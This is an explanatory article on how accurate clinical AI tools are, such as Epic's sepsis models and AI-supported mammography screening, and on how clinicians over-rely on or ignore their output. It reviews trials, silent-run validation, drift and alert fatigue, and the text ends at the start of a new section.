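Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of the hospitalisations, and a flag raised before any sign of treatment was about as informative as picking a patient at random. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so if a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them, her order could raise the score. This makes calibration harder, because she might reasonably take the resulting alert as evidence that the tool was good, when it only reflected her own suspicion.

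The 0.47 probably understates the tool's accuracy somewhat. Kamran and colleagues treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that someone had recognised sepsis. The lactate test was the first of these orders in 47 percent of the sepsis cases, and doctors also order it for other reasons. The early scores were also based on less data. But even the figure in the middle row of the table is far below what Epic had reported.

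### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It is built from many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Using the same patients makes the comparison much fairer than one between separate studies. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the revised model's from 0.82 to 0.92. When each model was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 7 to 14 percent of the original's flags were correct, compared with 13 to 26 percent of the revised model's.

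The revised model is clearly better, but a clinician still couldn't carry her trust in it from one of these hospitals to another.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
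| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC, but a flag there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Alert levels also differed between systems, so a score of 20 would be above the alert level in Michigan but well below it in the other three.

Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them. A nurse would have had no good reason to be reassured by the lack of an alert for these patients.

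A high AUROC can overstate a model's skill, depending on which patients are in the test. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied the revised model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The overall AUROC was 0.89, using the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model. But 68 percent of those visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the model's apparent skill was therefore probably in distinguishing seriously ill people from those fit to go home, which doctors can usually do without it. The same effect may have raised the results at MetroHealth and Emory, which did best in the four-system study, because their median stay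 was only about five hours.

Accuracy also varied by setting. For sepsis within the next eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They also repeated Kamran's test. Accuracy on their main definition held up when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but fell to 0.75 for scores from before the first lactate order. So the revised model seems to depend far less than the original on what doctors have already worked out.

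It is less certain whether these tools save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that found a possible benefit from Epic's sepsis model. In that study, Cull and colleagues reported 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. They compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced and identified sepsis cases through billing codes. If a hospital starts looking harder for sepsis, it will find milder cases, and its death rate among sepsis patients will fall even if every patient fares the same as before.

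According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. A doctor who changes jobs could easily find the other version in use under nearly the same name.

### A screening trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) produced much stronger evidence because it tested what happened to patients when radiologists used the software. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

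In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that roughly a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to finish reading before turning on the marks. They were also instructed to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously false.

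*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
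| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30% | 26% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms hardly changed. The researchers had also set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI support was no more than 20 percent higher than with standard reading. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, which is within that margin. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 with standard reading, a difference that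 could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers.

The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may well have helped. Some might never have caused harm, yet sensitivity counts every one as a success. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless.

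A radiologist at one of the four trial sites has better grounds for trusting this arrangement than almost any user of a sepsis score. The grounds are weaker elsewhere, because all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines, the software was Transpara version 1.7.0, and 11 of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that it takes little to get started, in principle just connecting the software to existing computer systems. That seems to understate the work, since a clinic with other machines would at least need to check that about a tenth of its own examinations score 10, because the score decides who gets a second reader.

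MASAI tested the software together with rules for using it, including the hidden marks and the second reader for high scores. A clinic that installs the same software without those rules is using it in a way the trial didn't test. The results also don't show how well calibrated the individual radiologists were, because they measure accuracy, not reliance.

### How accuracy changes

Even an accuracy figure from the hospital where a tool is used goes out of date. Drift, a change in a tool's accuracy over time, can happen without any change to the software. A bad influenza season brings in more patients who have fevers and fast pulses but no sepsis, so a larger share of sepsis flags will be wrong. Changes in medical practice can also cause drift. For example, if surgeons begin giving preventive antibiotics to more patients, a model that treats antibiotics as a sign of infection will raise more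 false alarms.

A tool can also change the records that people later use to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having suspected sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient also has a failing organ for some other reason, he meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. The four health systems recorded about as much sepsis before and after they switched to the revised model, so the effect was probably small there. But they had already used the original model's alerts for years, and a hospital with no previous alerts might see a larger effect.

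Problems caused by new equipment are harder to notice. If a Swedish clinic replaced its mammography machines and the new images were slightly softer, the share of examinations that score 10 might fall from 10 percent to 5 percent. Half the women who should have had two readers would then have only one. The software would run normally, and the radiologists would probably notice only a slightly lighter workload.

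Vendor updates can change a tool's accuracy overnight, usually for the better, but they can also change what a given score means. Michigan Medicine's alerts for the original sepsis model went off at a score of 6. At Mass General Brigham, a cut-off of 9 on the revised model would have flagged 21 percent of all visits, so a hospital that switched versions and kept a cut-off of 6 could have swamped its staff with alerts. Tools based on language models are updated more often, and Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that their frequent revisions make continuing checks necessary. A doctor who has learned which mistakes her note-writing software tends to make may be using a different model a few months later.

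A model's accuracy doesn't always drift over short periods. Dutta and colleagues calculated the revised sepsis model's accuracy for each week of a five-and-a-half-month study and detected no change.

### Running a tool silently

A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In silent running, the tool works on live data, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its output. Paul Testa, chief health informatics officer at NYU Langone Health in New York, says in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support* that NYU Langone does this before it introduces any tool, and that staff watch each one in the background for months.

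The Mass General Brigham study was a silent run, meaning that clinicians could not see the model's scores. Staff first matched each of the model's inputs to the corresponding item in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The researchers then compared the scores with what had happened to the patients, and read a random sample of 35 records to check that their computer queries were identifying sepsis correctly.

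The team used three standard definitions of what counts as sepsis and when it begins. At a balanced cut-off, 11 percent of flags were correct under one definition, 7 percent under another and 6 percent under the third. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing the results could pick the one that made the tool look most accurate.

A hospital can compare scores with outcomes to see how many sepsis cases each cut-off would catch and how many flagged patients staff would have to assess. At Mass General Brigham, a cut-off of 9 would have caught 82 percent of cases, and staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced cut-off was 18. It would have caught 69 percent of cases, with one flag in five correct, but it would still have flagged more than a third of all patients admitted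 this way.

NYU Langone then runs a limited live test. For a tool meant to help with high-risk diagnoses in the emergency department, a small group of physician leaders gets the alerts in real time and checks whether they are accurate, timely and relevant. Timeliness is worth checking separately because a correct alert can arrive after the doctor has already made the diagnosis.

During silent running, nobody acts on the tool's output, so the tool can't influence the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it. Those outcomes can still be wrong for the patients the tool would help most, those whose sepsis nobody recognised. Their records may contain no culture or antibiotic order. They would then count as patients without sepsis, and a correct flag would count as a false alarm.

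Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a tool's accuracy precisely. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had a combined 102 cases in five and a half months, even under the definition that found the most. If the tool caught 60 percent of them, the margin of error for that figure would be nearly 10 percentage points either way.

A silent run measures a tool's accuracy but not whether clinicians follow or reject its output, because they never see it. This is its biggest limitation for studying calibration. Dutta and colleagues also warn that good accuracy in a silent run doesn't necessarily mean patients will benefit. A tool that catches 82 percent of cases may do nothing for them if nurses have learned to dismiss its alerts.

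A hospital may also be unable to test a model silently once it depends on the model's alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The hospitals instead switched their alerts to the revised model and kept the original running in the background. Any hospital could do the same when a vendor replaces a model, if the vendor lets the old one keep running.

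### When the software makes the image

Image reconstruction is harder to check because the radiologist normally has no other version of the image. If the network smooths away a nodule that then appears on a scan a year later, the nodule will look new, or like one she missed.

Average measures of image quality are poor at detecting this kind of error. A CT slice is typically a grid of 512 by 512 points. If it covers 350 millimetres of the body, a nodule 5 millimetres across takes up about 42 of the 262,144 points, or roughly one in 6,000. A network could erase the nodule and still score very well on average difference from the true image. A radiologist rating the images for sharpness would not catch the error either, and may well prefer the smoother image.

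Finding such errors requires a reference image. One method is to discard some measurements from a complete scan, have the network reconstruct the image from the rest, and compare the result with the full version. Another is to scan a phantom, an object containing inserts of known size and contrast. With either method, the useful result is how many small lesions of each kind disappeared and how many were falsely added. Phantoms are much simpler than people, though, so a network that reproduces a plastic disc well may still reproduce a faint, irregular tumour badly. A department can come closer to a silent run by reconstructing the same patients' measurements with both the old and new methods for a few weeks and having radiologists examine the differences. At very low doses, however, the older method's image may be too noisy for radiologists to tell which of the two is right.

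Errors in image reconstruction also affect later tools. Detection software can't mark a nodule that reconstruction has removed from the image. The radiologist sees a clean image with no marks and may feel doubly reassured, although both the image and the missing mark depend on the same reconstruction network. Updating the reconstruction software may also change the images that detection tools receive, so a department has reason to retest those tools after an update.

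## How often do clinicians follow wrong output?

Most of the evidence on how clinicians respond to a tool's errors comes from experiments. Researchers choose cases whose answers they know, show clinicians some wrong output, and count how often the clinicians also get the case wrong. The reported rates range from about 7 percent to more than half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted and whom they tested, so averaging the figures would be a mistake.

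### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Categories 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

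| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are large, but inexperienced radiologists may have followed fewer than 80 percent of the wrong suggestions, because they could misrate a mammogram without choosing the category the system had suggested. Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion either, so we can't tell how much the right suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones hurt. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 percent of the mammograms correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised that by 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40.

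Some of the wrong ratings may also have mattered little, since patients in categories 1 and 2 get the same care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, accepted any rating in the same group as the true one (1–2, 3 or 4–5). Under that rule, the results of Dratsch and colleagues might have looked less dramatic. Still, it is hard to see why very experienced radiologists would misrate more than half of a set of mammograms unless the suggestions had swayed them.

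Physicians who have studied the weaknesses of AI also follow some of its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference sources, or both. The researchers gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

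Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which version each participant had received. The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1 percent in the group with planted errors.

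Those averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, its leading diagnosis was right in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors. The errors would then have lowered accuracy by roughly 29 points in those cases, about twice the difference between the averages. Since all 44 physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that physicians who took it could still be misled, even when they were free to ignore the AI.

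### Errors the software made itself

A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case, which a real tool would rarely get wrong. Studies that use the output of working software avoid this problem.

In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) showed 223 physicians and nurses photographs of wounds and asked whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge. Each participant first judged photographs without help, then judged six more with a neural network's recommendations, some of which were wrong. Across the 1,338 assisted decisions, the odds of a correct answer were ten times as high when the recommendation was right as when it was wrong.

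Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If clinicians decided correctly 40 percent of the time when the recommendation was wrong, ten times the odds would mean they decided correctly 87 percent of the time when it was right. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report the result as a tenfold increase in the probability of a correct decision, which is impossible if the starting probability is above 10 percent.

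Overall, the AI had no clear effect on accuracy, because the right recommendations helped and the wrong ones did harm. Experienced and better-qualified participants were more accurate, but these differences were much smaller than the effect of the recommendation. Participants' stated trust in AI made no significant difference, which is another reason to be wary of measuring reliance with a questionnaire. An earlier paper on the same task, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues' *Automation bias in AI-decision support* (2024), reports that the researchers hadn't told participants that the recommendations could be wrong. A warning might have made them more careful.

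Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a much lower figure, about 7 percent. They asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with predictions from a neural network, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least that percentage of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate had been correct moved to the wrong side of the threshold, where the software's prediction also lay.

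The 7 percent is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the software was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The share must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the software was wrong, and that is the figure to compare with over-reliance rates elsewhere. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the software. People who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number, and an expert whose first estimate was 23 percent could easily have crossed the threshold without the software. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

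Even when the experts didn't accept a prediction, seeing it also shifted their own estimates partway towards it, an effect called anchoring. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it), the average shift was 0.51. An expert who first estimated 20 percent and then saw a prediction of 40 percent would typically end up near 30 percent, which is across the threshold for sequencing, although a computer log would show that she had rejected the prediction. Giving two estimates equal weight is sensible if they are equally good and independent, but the experts also moved, though less, towards predictions that were worse than their own first estimates.

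The fifth study shows most clearly why a comparison group matters. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background without showing the physician its output. The researchers then checked whether the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion.

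| First diagnoses that matched the suggestion | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

Physicians made the same mistake as the language model in 57 percent of consultations when they saw its wrong suggestion and in 40 percent when the suggestion was hidden, presumably because a case that misleads a language model often misleads a doctor too. The 57 percent therefore includes mistakes that physicians would have made without the suggestion. After adjustment, the rate was 17 percentage points higher when the wrong suggestion was displayed, with a confidence interval from 3 points lower to 37 points higher. This suggests over-reliance, but the difference could be due to chance.

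The physicians also seem to have been somewhat selective about which suggestions they followed. When their first diagnosis would otherwise have differed from the suggestion, seeing it led them to adopt it in about 28 percent of consultations if it was wrong and 49 percent if it was right. Both estimates are imprecise because the groups were small.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong output. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Among the pathology experts, those with more years of practice also depended less on the software.

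Findings differ on how fully experience protects clinicians from following wrong output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, bulges that can burst. When software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent among inexperienced readers and from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63 percent among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

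The type of error may explain why very experienced readers resisted the software here but not in the mammography study. Some of the false marks were on normal variants, such as an artery that briefly divides in two. A specialist can recognise the variant and see why the software marked it. But a BI-RADS category is a judgement of degree, so a radiologist who would have chosen 3 may find nothing in the image that rules out 4. Choudhury and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which sizeable groups of radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed wrong advice.

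Specialists doing familiar work had the lowest rate of changing a right answer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. In 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 of these cases (14 percent). In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, a group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the participants and the task may explain the difference. The measures also differ, because Küper and colleagues counted only changes of mind, whereas the nurses may have accepted some wrong recommendations that matched what they already thought.

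Time pressure has a less certain effect. The pathology experts made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. They crossed to the wrong side of the 25 percent line in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. Their average dependence on the software rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a modest but statistically significant increase. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the errors worse, since these estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. With so few cases, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy day, when the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

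Liu and colleagues cite a systematic review in which people deferred to automation more when its output was harder to verify. That fits the contrast between aneurysms and BI-RADS categories, but none of the five main experiments varied only the difficulty of checking. Clinicians also tend to be less sure of their own answers on harder cases, so a study would have to separate the effect of low confidence from the effect of difficulty in checking.

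How clinicians check AI output may matter as much as how hard it is to check. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, about as many said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A radiologist can therefore become surer of an answer without looking at the image again. The pathology experts were also more confident with AI, and they depended on it more when they felt more confident.

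The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which ought to encourage trust. It had no comparison group that saw errors from the start, so the effect of this early run is unknown. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions made no difference to whether physicians accepted later ones. An experiment lasting an hour or two can't reproduce clinical work, where a clinician may see months of correct output before an important error.

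Persuasive reasoning from an AI seems dangerous, at least for beginners. EndoAI (2026) summarises a study of students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. Of those who got no AI explanation, 21 percent made the right diagnosis, compared with 23 percent of those who got a correct explanation and 9 percent of those who got a misleading one. Both kinds of explanation raised the students' confidence. The misleading explanations often drew a false conclusion from accurate facts, so the students may have responded to the argument rather than to a confident tone. DHInsights (2026) reports that explanations also did harm in some situations in a skin-lesion study of primary care physicians and laypeople.

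### From the experiment to the ward

Suggestions were wrong far more often in these experiments than they are in many of the tools hospitals use. They were wrong for 30 percent of the last 40 mammograms, half of the second group's cases in the Pakistani trial, and more than a third of the simulated consultations. The results therefore can't predict how many patients a real tool will harm.

Suppose clinicians accept half of a tool's wrong outputs. If 30 percent of its outputs are wrong, they accept 150 errors in every 1,000 cases. If 2 percent are wrong, they accept 10. Clinicians who rarely see errors may also stop looking for them, so they could accept a larger share of the more accurate tool's errors. But even if they accepted 90 percent, that would be only 18 errors in every 1,000 cases. The experiments may therefore understate the share of errors that clinicians accept and greatly overstate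 the number they accept per 1,000 cases.

This argument doesn't apply to every built-in tool. Most of a sepsis model's alerts may be false, and a nurse who sees many false alerts has good reason to doubt the next one. An AI-drafted note could contain dozens of statements, so many notes can contain an error even when the error rate per statement is low.

Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. The hidden suggestions in the Spanish study showed that software and doctors often go wrong on the same patients. A clinician is less likely to notice an error in such a case, but the error also does less damage, because she might well have been wrong without the software. A planted error in a case she would normally get right is easier to notice but does more damage if she accepts it. An experiment with planted errors could therefore underestimate how often clinicians accept the errors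 of real tools and overestimate how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

Participants may be careless with written cases because their mistakes harm no patient, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge of their own study. But they may also be more careful than usual, because they know researchers are watching and nobody interrupts them to ask about another patient. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. The mix of cases can also be unusual. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand's *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), half of the mammograms came from women with cancer, whereas in the Swedish screening trial radiologists found cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women. Radiologists who expect to find cancer in half of the images have more reason to believe a false mark.

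Results can depend on who decides that an output was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 secondary school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI. When the researchers scored the answers against the labels in a public database, the AI raised accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent. A panel of three radiology readers then judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. On the other 27, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Whether the students seemed to over-rely on the AI also depended on how the researchers treated the indeterminate images. Students aren't clinicians, but the same problem applies to any experiment on borderline images.

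Evidence from real patients is scarce, because hospitals seldom record what a clinician thought before she saw the output. Software that interprets electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, is one exception, because hospitals have used it for decades and an expert can re-read the tracing afterwards. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, a lower rate than in several of the experiments. Ten percent of cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to control the rhythm and prevent clots.

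### Can following a tool too readily still improve care?

A clinician who follows some of a tool's errors may still make better decisions than she would alone if the tool is usually right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) offers some support for this view. Participants interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing an AI's decision and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would help on balance unless it was wrong in more than about 74 percent of examinations (13.4 / (13.4 + 4.8)). For students, who gained 13.0 points from right output and lost 9.6 from wrong output, the threshold is about 58 percent.

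This calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a tool with a different error rate, and that every mistake matters equally. If replacing a right answer with a wrong one did ten times as much harm as replacing a wrong answer with a right one did good, the first group would benefit only if the AI was wrong in less than about 22 percent of examinations. Many tools meet that standard, but a hospital can't assume its own does without testing it.

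Other experiments gave more mixed results. The dermatologists corrected 139 wrong answers after seeing right advice and abandoned 82 right answers after seeing wrong advice, a net gain of about 1 percent of all their decisions. The Spanish physicians included the right diagnosis among their three choices in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it. They gained most on the hardest cases. In an exploratory comparison, accuracy on the easiest quarter of cases was about 8 points lower with the assistant, perhaps because it had little to add and could still mislead them. The overall gain may be larger than it would be in practice, because the physicians without the assistant couldn't look anything up. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

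The best support for the argument comes from trials with real patients. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews two trials of software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. In one, with 685 patients, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In the other, with 1,058 patients, it raised the share from 20.3 to 29.1 percent. In the Swedish screening trial, doctors with AI support also found more cancers, with hardly any more false alarms. Doctors in these trials surely made some errors by following the software, but they found more disease overall. Sánchez considers this evidence stronger than the evidence of harm, which comes from single studies or studies with weak designs.

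These trials are good evidence for tools that draw attention to something a doctor can inspect. They are much weaker evidence for tools that produce a risk score, a summary or a suggested diagnosis, which is harder to check on the spot. The colonoscopy trials also didn't measure deaths from cancer or how many cancers the software prevented.

An average improvement can also hide harm in the decisions that matter most. The pathology experts' estimates were about 2 percentage points closer to the truth when they used AI without the countdown, and 3 points closer when they used it with the countdown. But in 38 of the 67 times an expert crossed the 25 percent line to agree with the software, the expert moved to the wrong side. Overestimating the tumour cells in a sample can lead a laboratory to run a genetic test that the sample can't support, and the test may then miss a mutation that would have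 changed the patient's treatment.

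## When do clinicians disregard correct output?

Clinicians can under-rely on an accurate tool by rejecting its correct output. In a computer log, this looks the same as a sensible decision to ignore a tool that is usually wrong. A nurse who dismisses nine alerts in ten may be rejecting good advice, or she may have noticed that nine in ten are false.

### What an override rate can't show

Clinicians override most of the alerts in health records. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system, with a median of 87 percent. *Why do users override alerts?* states that clinicians don't accept or act on about 90 percent of decision-support alerts. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules, such as warning whenever two particular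 drugs appear together, and don't use machine learning. But an AI risk score may trigger alerts in the same kind of pop-up, and a busy clinician has little reason to treat them differently.

The number of alerts limits how carefully anyone can read them. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where alerts interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month. Staff spent about 71 hours a month on them, or just under five seconds per alert. That is enough time to read a line and click, but not to open the chart and check a blood result.

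Many overrides are correct. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts nurses to request a suicide assessment because depression appears in the patient's list of diagnoses, regardless of why the patient came to hospital. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* points out that a doctor may also override a drug warning because she already knows about the interaction and is monitoring it, or because she wants the combined effect.

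An override rate alone doesn't show how often clinicians disregard significant alerts. One academic medical centre reviewed its alerts and found that 92 percent were clinically insignificant. Patients averaged 48 alerts per admission, of which about four were significant. Suppose clinicians there overrode 87 percent of alerts, the median rate for drug interactions. They would override 870 of every 1,000 alerts. Those 870 could all be among the 920 insignificant alerts, or they could include all 80 significant ones.

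### How false alerts teach clinicians to ignore true ones

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive too many unhelpful alerts and stop paying attention to them. According to *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, researchers have mostly inferred it from override rates and response times, assuming that fatigued clinicians dismiss alerts without considering their content.

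Much of alert fatigue could be learning rather than tiredness. A nurse who checks 20 alerts and finds that 18 are false has learned that the tool's positive predictive value is probably low. If it is 10 percent and each check takes five minutes, she spends an average of 50 minutes for each real case she finds. That may be worth the time for sepsis, but probably not for a routine vaccine reminder. If she ignores the vaccine reminders, she will miss some correct ones, but her trust in the tool may still be well calibrated.

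A clinician who has learned to dismiss unimportant alerts may come to dismiss important ones too, for example if a warning about a dangerous allergy looks much like one about a trivial interaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alerts create and that leads clinicians to overlook true ones.

A clinician who dismisses alerts unread will rarely find out which were right, so she misses the evidence that would change her mind. For example, a nurse who had stopped reading alerts from Epic's original sepsis model might never notice that the revised model's alerts were better.

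The number of alerts may also matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study by Slight and colleagues in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But nurses with more alerts probably also saw more false ones and may have had busier shifts, so the study can't separate the effect of volume from the effects of false alerts and workload. A hospital may need to remove even some accurate alerts if the problem is volume, but it needs better alerts if the problem is false ones.

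### Physicians with access to a better model

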